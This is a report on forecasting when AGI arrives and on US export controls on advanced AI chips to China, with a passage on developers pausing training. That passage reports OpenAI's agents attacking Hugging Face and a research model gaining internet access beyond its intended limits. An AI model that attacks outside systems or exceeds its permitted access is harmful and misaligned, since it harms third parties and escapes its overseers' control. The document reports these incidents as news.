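Someone who goes from 80% to 20% has almost reversed her view, yet her median moves by only four and a half years. One reason is that the medians for the two cases are only eight years apart. If she were certain that the recipe was sufficient, her median would be the end of 2030, and if she were certain that it wasn't, the end of 2038. Any mixture of the two cases has a median between those dates. Even if she were certain that an idea was missing, she would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at 25%.

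The median also does not reflect how late the later outcomes are. If every outcome after 2050 moved to 2150, no median in the table would change.

A timeline forecast can depend more on how fast the current recipe would reach AGI than on whether it would get there. If the forecaster who gives the recipe an 80% chance of working had a median of eight years for that case instead of four, her overall median would move to the second half of 2035. Lowering the 80% to 50% and keeping the four-year median would move it only to late 2033.

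The size of the missing idea matters mainly to people who think one is missing. If it is as large as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, the search formula uses 16 instead of 9. The median then moves from mid-2036 to about mid-2040 for someone who sees a 20% chance that no idea is missing, but only to early 2032 for someone who puts that chance at 80%. If two ideas of the smaller size are missing and researchers look for both at once, the median for the person at 20% is late 2044.

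### What drives the late dates

The last column of the table spans 46 years, and almost all of that range comes from the second case. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2050 is less than 2% in the first case and 30% in the second. Under the search formula, the chance of continued failure falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$, which is so slow that the average wait is infinite, even though the median is nine years.

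Suppose the search instead followed the same kind of curve as the first case, with the chance of continued failure halving every nine years. At 20% belief, the median would move by about half a year, to the start of 2037, but the year the chance reaches 90% would fall from 2092 to 2057. The history of AI contains too few major advances to show which curve is right, so forecasts' 90% dates, including the ones above, deserve little trust.

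### What another good year would show

Suppose AI progresses in 2027 as fast as it did in 2026. How much should that raise a forecaster's belief in sufficiency? Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of the chances that each side gave to what happened:

$$\frac{P(\text{sufficient} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{insufficient} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{sufficient})}{P(\text{insufficient})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{sufficient})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{insufficient})}$$

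Suppose supporters gave such a year a 90% chance and critics gave it 70%, since most critics expect models to keep improving for a while. After such a year, someone who had been 50% confident in sufficiency would be 56% confident (odds of 9 to 7).

Even this increase is too large if the year ends without AGI. In the illustration, sufficiency implied a 16% chance of AGI during 2027 and insufficiency implied none, so a year without AGI is slight evidence against sufficiency. The probability of continued progress without AGI is 0.84 × 0.9, or 0.76, under sufficiency and 0.70 under insufficiency, so belief in sufficiency rises only to 52%. A flat year would be much stronger evidence. If supporters gave it a 10% chance and critics gave it 30%, belief would fall to 22%.

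Results that the two sides consider unequally likely are more useful evidence than another year of rising scores. One example would be an agent that learned enough from months on a job to outperform a new copy with the same files. If supporters gave this a 40% chance of happening in 2027 and critics gave it 10%, seeing it happen would raise belief in the supporters' view from 50% to about 77%, again assuming no AGI that year.

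METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This speedup could shorten the timeline in both cases, because AI that speeds up research also speeds up the search for a missing idea. If everything in both cases went 1.7 times as fast, the median at 50% belief would move from late 2033 to early 2031 with no change in the weights. That calculation overstates the effect, since faster research doesn't make new chip factories go up faster, and the four-year median may already allow for some acceleration. The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

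### How published models treat a plateau

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how forecasters can build a plateau into a model. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI by comparing the task with several biological processes. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in 30 years, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently. Repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹. She weighted these and other comparisons, then estimated when developers could afford each amount of compute. Her median was around 2050. In her model, growth in spending and improvements in chips and algorithms all eventually level off, so AI could stall if developers ran out of affordable compute before reaching the required amount. She also gave a 10% probability that even her largest estimate was too small.

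The AI Futures Project's model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Lifland and colleagues have proposed basing this estimate on AI companies' revenue, as well as on time horizons and the speed-up of programmers. Slower growth in the model's inputs can produce a plateau. The project expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress unless automated research made up for it.

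The project's November update also used Bayesian reasoning. Lifland and colleagues kept their existing assumptions, simulated many possible futures, and discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. Few simulations would have matched, because they had thought such a speed-up very unlikely. They then also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2-fold. This made the forecasts slower, because the remaining futures tended to have less rapid growth. But the method can only choose among futures the model can produce, so it would miss a ten-year wait for a new kind of memory if no simulation included one.

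Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model includes the rest of the economy. Investment pays for compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users can change how much effective compute full automation requires. Because the model also limits how far hardware and software can improve, a high enough requirement leaves part of the economy unautomated.

All three models treat the possibility that current methods are insufficient for AGI mainly as a very large compute requirement. None includes a separate delay for finding a new idea, which makes sense if algorithms improve through many small steps. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a particular breakthrough would need to add that case, as in the illustration above.

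### From AGI to a changed economy

AGI and transformative AI are different milestones and need separate forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues treat the survey date for full automation of labor as including the time needed for economic deployment. But the survey told respondents to ignore adoption, so its late date can't measure how long adoption takes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a long delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Each stage has its own pace, and better models directly speed up only the first. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged the machines and retrained the workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also can't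 safely use a new system widely until they have learned from limited use how it fails. The essay's example is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests. It missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and more computing power could not have revealed this without a trial there.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports them, even though an AI company should find AI unusually easy to adopt. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Yet by METR's estimate, the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the employees are even roughly right, most of their individual productivity gains don't reach the company's overall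 results.

The comparison is rough, because people can overestimate how much AI helps them and because the comparison covers only AI that people still direct. The more serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AGI could speed up its own adoption. Companies had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but they already know how to use a capable remote employee. An AGI could read a company's manuals, ask about any gaps, and write the software that connects it to the old accounting system. It could also advise thousands of companies at once on how to reorganise.

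The objection is strong for office work but much weaker where the delay comes from outside the company. A more intelligent designer can't speed up a clinical trial that follows patients for five years, and a legislature can refuse to license an AI doctor. A forecaster could therefore expect software and finance to change within a few years of AGI, and hospitals and construction to take decades. The adoption lag might then matter more to her forecast than sufficiency. If she gives sufficiency a 50% probability, a five-year lag puts the median for transformation in late 2038, and a 20-year lag puts it in late 2053.

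### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also delay AGI by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 for safety and security reasons, not because they had found that more training no longer helped.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes this to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and to signs that OpenAI's next model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Straits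 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

At the end of November, Anthropic was still delaying pretraining of its next model, which it had moved from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to improve later models' abilities. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

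Six weeks can matter in a race between companies often only a few months apart, but will barely change a forecast whose median is years away. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models in the meantime, and its competitors can keep training theirs.

A rule that delays every new model could have a larger effect. Suppose a model takes 60 days to build and researchers need each model to build the next. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 74 days and slow progress by about a fifth, and a 60-day wait would slow it by half. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. UNN reports that Amodei had recommended waits of 60 to 90 days.

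Altman and Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A limit set well above human level might not delay AGI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Such pacing would also be easier to include in a forecast.

Outsiders could mistake a deliberate pause for a technical limit. Anthropic has suspended public releases of new frontier models, so public scores could flatten while its internal models kept improving. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos, but that the internal models show a clear acceleration. Before treating a year of flat scores as evidence of a technical limit, a forecaster should check whether companies were still training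 and releasing their best models.

Forecasters also need to state whether they allow for such slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who gives that outcome a 60% chance on the same assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, should put the overall chance at 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

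## What US chip export controls restrict

The United States limits China's access to advanced AI chips by requiring export licences from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls cover finished AI chips, the servers that contain them, the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to the chips, and chipmaking equipment. Since 19 November 2026, they have also applied when Chinese companies rent the computing power of chips in other countries.

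The controls apply to chips anywhere in the world. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with US technology needs a licence to be shipped to China, just as a chip shipped from California would. A chip remains under control even after a foreign company has built it into a server, according to the National Law Review (2026). BIS reviews some licence applications case by case and normally refuses others under a presumption of denial.

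### How BIS counts performance

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

Here $M$ is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second, and $b$ is the number of bits in each number it works on. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Most AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by $b$ gives them roughly the same rating at either precision. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840.

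Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China. Some weaker chips with high performance for their area also need one, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits how quickly a model produces tokens. When BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, it therefore set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. The ratings below are calculated from the manufacturers' published peak speeds.

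| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of exports to China |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 calculates no faster than the H100 but has more and faster memory. The MI325X only just fits under the TPP limit.

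### From the first controls to the H200

The current controls began with a rule issued on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The chip limit applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections.

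A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping connection speed from the test, and a companion rule tightened the equipment controls. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. Equipment controls work more slowly than chip controls, but they can affect far more computing power because each machine helps make chips for years.

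In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It would have sorted every country into tiers with different access to chips. It also put export controls on the unpublished weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

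Trump then went further and, in December 2025, said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip below both limits in the table qualifies for case-by-case review if it was already on sale in the United States and the exporter meets several conditions:

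- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for US users.
- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

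If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, for instance, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The allowance grows with US purchases of the same chip, so it stops growing once US customers switch to newer ones.

The government collects a further 25% charge as a tariff (Financial Express, 2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the required testing takes place in the United States, so the chips incur the tariff when they enter the country on their way to China.

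The easier review applied only to chips going to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

### The rule on rented computing

A Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia by renting them from somebody else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. BIS had advised that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

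The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

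Converted to H100s, the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 758$$

which matches the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. Running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s could complete a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the compute used for GPT-4. The diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

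The threshold applies to the computing power that the listed companies receive, so a data centre with 100,000 chips can rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers without triggering the rule. But BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten sites and trained one model across all of them would probably exceed the threshold. It might stay under the limit if it used each site separately to answer customers' questions, since that work is easy to divide. The threshold therefore seems likely to restrict the training of large models more than their everyday use.

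Exporters must do much of the enforcement. An exporter must obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS will presume the exporter knew of the prohibited use. The restriction also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a non-Chinese firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese firm.

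The rule can also cover chips installed years ago. If a data centre in Singapore loses its European customers and rents the same servers to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that may need a licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it isn't clear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

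The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services and content. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could rent any number of chips abroad to recommend videos to users, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The chips must be used only for this purpose, so a cluster that also trained a chatbot would not qualify.

### Five more countries, and chips made to order

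Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers owned by US companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence under this part of the rule, unless it will provide Chinese customers with computing power above the threshold. Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates has a new licence requirement, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies.

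A Chinese company might also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS has removed two ways of rebutting that presumption for designers from China, other listed countries and the five newly added ones. Designers from some friendly countries will also have trouble. Those headquartered in Israel, for example, can't qualify as "authorized" and need individual approval.

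The new rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes this as completing the withdrawal announced in May 2025. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips.

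### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS claims that its October 2023 rule already contained part of the new restriction. That rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now maintains that this always included chips in another country if a Chinese company was their main remote user. It invites companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Many of them will have relied on its earlier advice that renting out computing power needed no licence.

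The legal basis for the November rule is also open to challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without a new statute. It also sees signs of a split inside the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

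### What reached China

For most of 2026, Beijing limited H200 imports more than Washington did. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and issued import licences case by case. The first shipments arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

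This was hard to reconcile with the US rule, which favoured chips going to China. Sending the chips to Hong Kong satisfied both governments, because the city is outside the mainland but counts as China under US export rules. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* takes these figures from Reuters. The stored chips have more than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

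The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would average $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or through other buyers, or the estimate is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed data-centre chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS had released its new rule the day before, but it didn't withdraw the licences for direct sales. Nvidia was also under pressure from Congress and had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of selling to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI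 chips to China despite US approval* reports that he left after revelations about his personal life, including a relationship with a woman whom US authorities are investigating over possible links to Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling. Beijing denies trying to spy on him.

Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, a Russian-language report, quotes Kress as telling CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 to anyone. If so, the halt in shipments to China may partly reflect Nvidia retiring an old chip, two generations behind its best. The loss is small for Nvidia, because licensed sales to China made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter.

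Chinese developers also seem to have used chips that no licence allowed them to buy. US officials have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwells, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Such patterns could identify the type of chip but not its location, so they can't distinguish chips smuggled into China from chips rented in Malaysia. Until November, companies widely believed such rentals were legal.

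Shortly before the November rule, Chinese officials warned that more restrictions would disrupt global supply chains. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in the week the rule took effect. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

Congress has considered going further against smuggling with the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to build security features into chips, such as a way to check each chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the bill in March, calling the proposed mechanisms untested and possibly unworkable. Any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January and can revise it afterwards.

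## How the expected date of AGI bears on chip controls

Supporters of strict controls on AI chips often expect AGI soon, while people who want to sell the chips often expect it late or never. Holding China back by a year could matter a great deal if AGI is three years away, but in thirty years China can build its own chip industry. The value of controls also depends on whether they work, how easily China can copy American models, and what the United States does with its lead.

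### Control or diffusion

In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) drew on dozens of interviews to compare views on how widely the United States should share its AI technology. Supporters of control want to keep advanced chips and models within a small group of allies. Many of them expect sudden breakthroughs that will put the leading country far ahead, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in *Situational Awareness*. If they are right, even a brief delay to a rival may justify the controls.

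Supporters of diffusion want American AI to spread abroad quickly. Some of them sell it, while others think that AI is more like electricity than the atomic bomb, and that a country therefore gains more from using it widely over decades than from inventing it first. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British companies. US controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors in the same way.

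Winter-Levy calls these groupings crude. Some supporters of diffusion accept limited controls on hardware. Much of the debate concerns countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and someone can support selling chips to them while opposing sales to China. Another group would use chips as leverage, for instance by selling them only to countries that protect AI models from theft. That leverage will shrink as Chinese companies produce more chips.

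### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser when the Biden administration introduced the chip controls. In a January 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the government, ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself), or plateau for a long time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? And is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate American advances later? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. They discuss export controls in the four worlds where China is racing.

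| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as the US can enforce them | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
| Plateau | Still valuable for slowing China, if they don't hinder US sales elsewhere | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |

A plateau weakens the case for controls in both columns, but some case remains when catching up is hard. Controls can also be useless even when superintelligence is close. The reason catching up is easy matters too. A Chinese company that copies an American model by distillation (training its own model to imitate the other's answers) still needs chips to run the copy, whereas a company that can buy equally good Chinese chips doesn't need American ones.

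China may not be racing in the essay's sense. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan argues that China's policymakers and most of its AI industry care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about AGI. He attributes this partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. If he is right, the controls may be one reason China isn't racing, and removing them could change its strategy. Sullivan and Feldman likewise note that US policy affects which world comes about.

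### The argument that a plateau justifies looser controls

Sullivan called the Trump administration's decision to license Nvidia's H200 for China "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends the decision. The commentary traces the 2022 controls to a belief that more data, larger models and more compute would keep producing better AI. A blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was a few years away and needed chips that only the United States could supply. By February 2026, however, scaling seemed "to have hit a wall", and rival models had become nearly interchangeable. Strict controls would therefore end American sales in the world's largest chip market, leave that market to Chinese manufacturers, and achieve little.

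Later results contradict the claim about a wall, because Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising at about its usual rate through September 2026. The continued rise doesn't show that superintelligence is imminent, so someone could drop that claim and still hold that the strictest controls rest on an unlikely event.

The argument that a plateau would justify looser controls also has problems. Brookings cites Sullivan and Feldman's scenario in which controls should be tightest, but leaves out their scenario in which AI plateaus and controls remain valuable. It also argues that controls don't work well, since Chinese companies have built strong models despite them. That would be a reason to loosen controls whether or not AI plateaus.

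The commercial cost currently looks small, since licensed sales to China are about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the expected benefit of controls falls if superintelligence becomes less likely. Anyone who thought the controls barely worthwhile should then want to loosen them.

### Too late or too early

A broader objection is that chip controls fail no matter when AGI arrives. If it comes by 2028, decisions already made have largely settled who will have the chips, because new factories take years to build. If it takes decades, China will have its own chip industry, and the benefits will go to whoever makes the best use of AI. In the meantime, smugglers will keep supplying anyone willing to pay enough.

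Defenders of controls reply that this leaves out the years in between. A Chinese company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. A change in chip rules therefore starts to affect new models after one to two and a half years, though it affects the running of existing models sooner. New restrictions on chipmaking equipment would reduce China's chip output around the end of the decade and affect its models a year or two later. Defenders also doubt that China can catch up in advanced chipmaking before about 2035.

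New controls therefore help most if AGI arrives after they have taken effect but before China catches up. Suppose this period runs from 2 to 10 years from now for chips, and from 4 to 15 years for equipment. The table applies the illustrative forecast from the section on timelines, in which present methods either are enough for AGI or lack a necessary idea.

| Belief that present methods suffice | AGI arrives in 2 to 10 years (chips) | AGI arrives in 4 to 15 years (equipment) |
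|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 51% | 43% |
| 50% | 48% | 45% |
| 20% | 46% | 46% |

These chances hardly depend on whether present methods will be enough to reach AGI. Greater confidence in those methods raises the chance that AGI arrives before China catches up, but it also raises the chance that AGI arrives before the controls have any effect. The result would be very different for someone sure that AGI will arrive next year, or sure that it won't arrive before 2060. The lags apply only to changes in policy. Controls from 2022 and 2023 have already had time to work, and loosening them now would begin to show in Chinese models around 2028.

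### What controls do if AI levels off

If American and Chinese models became equally good and stopped improving, a country with ten times as much compute could still run ten times as many copies of them. It could use those copies for work that doesn't require AGI, such as searching for security flaws, analysing satellite images or designing weapons.

Several Chinese developers have had trouble serving their customers. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek restricted access to its service for software developers after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it lacked chips. According to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Moonshot AI later paused new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity. But AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, many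 of them in badly run data centres that belong to state-owned companies. If so, better management could relieve part of the shortage without imports.

A plateau would also make some American advantages less important. Running a model can require fewer cutting-edge chips than training one, so Chinese hardware could become good enough for many customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the race is becoming more about spreading AI through society and less about building the best model first. Chinese developers are well placed for this because most of them publish their models and charge little. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China commission that advises Congress, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Chip controls do little to stop someone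 in Brazil from downloading Qwen and running it on an American chip.

### The danger of a race

If AGI is near, a race to build it could be more dangerous than coming second, because developers who fear losing have a reason to skip safety tests. Winter-Levy reports an argument that chip controls can reduce this danger by limiting the number of competitors, since a race among four or more countries would be harder to manage than one between two. This argument supports keeping the largest clusters out of the Gulf states more clearly than blocking China, which is already competing.

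A larger American lead could also make it easier for AI companies to be cautious. A company that is a year ahead, rather than a month, can delay a model for two months of testing and stay in front. But the lead helps only if the company uses it for testing, and it may try to extend the lead instead. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that Washington and Beijing might agree to limit development while safety work catches up, although they think mutual distrust would make such a deal fragile. Chip controls could make Beijing more willing to negotiate by reducing its hope of winning, or less willing if it sees them as an attempt to keep China weak.

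Short timelines raise the stakes, but they don't determine whether chip controls make the outcome better or worse. Someone who thinks AGI is close could therefore oppose new controls if they also think cooperation is the best protection.

### How much the controls have achieved

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts China's share of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 at about 15%, and the United States' share at about 75%. By either comparison, China has around one-seventh of the world's AI computing power.

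The share would be smaller without smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips most likely totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, or about a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records support the idea that many came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The November rule on renting should reduce those figures if companies obey it.

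Training a leading model requires enough chips in one place, so national totals can be misleading. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China could already bring together enough chips for one laboratory to match an American training run on 100,000 chips, and perhaps runs several times larger. It predicts that this will become much harder around 2030, when a single model may need millions of chips. Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China.

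Contrary to the usual rule about timelines, chip controls may matter more if AGI arrives later. China may still be able to gather enough chips to compete if AGI arrives in the next year or two, but its chip shortage could be decisive if AGI arrives around 2030 through further scaling. This could change if AGI requires a new idea. CSIS expects China to look for algorithms that need much less compute, and controls would lose much of their effect if it found one good enough. But if the new idea needed large-scale training, the country with more chips could exploit it faster.

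#### Chinese chip production

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment have had the clearest effect. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI Frontiers argues that without US pressure, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. It could then have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Instead, Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company, compared with the 200,000 that a US official expected it to produce in 2025.

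*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, deliberately assumes high production at Huawei: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, it estimates that the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's total in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly.

Memory may limit Huawei even more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia's lead in total computing power, which narrows from roughly 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028.

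In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's chip production. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies (the silicon that does the calculations) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips. But those dies would still need memory, which probably explains much of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate.

#### Chinese models

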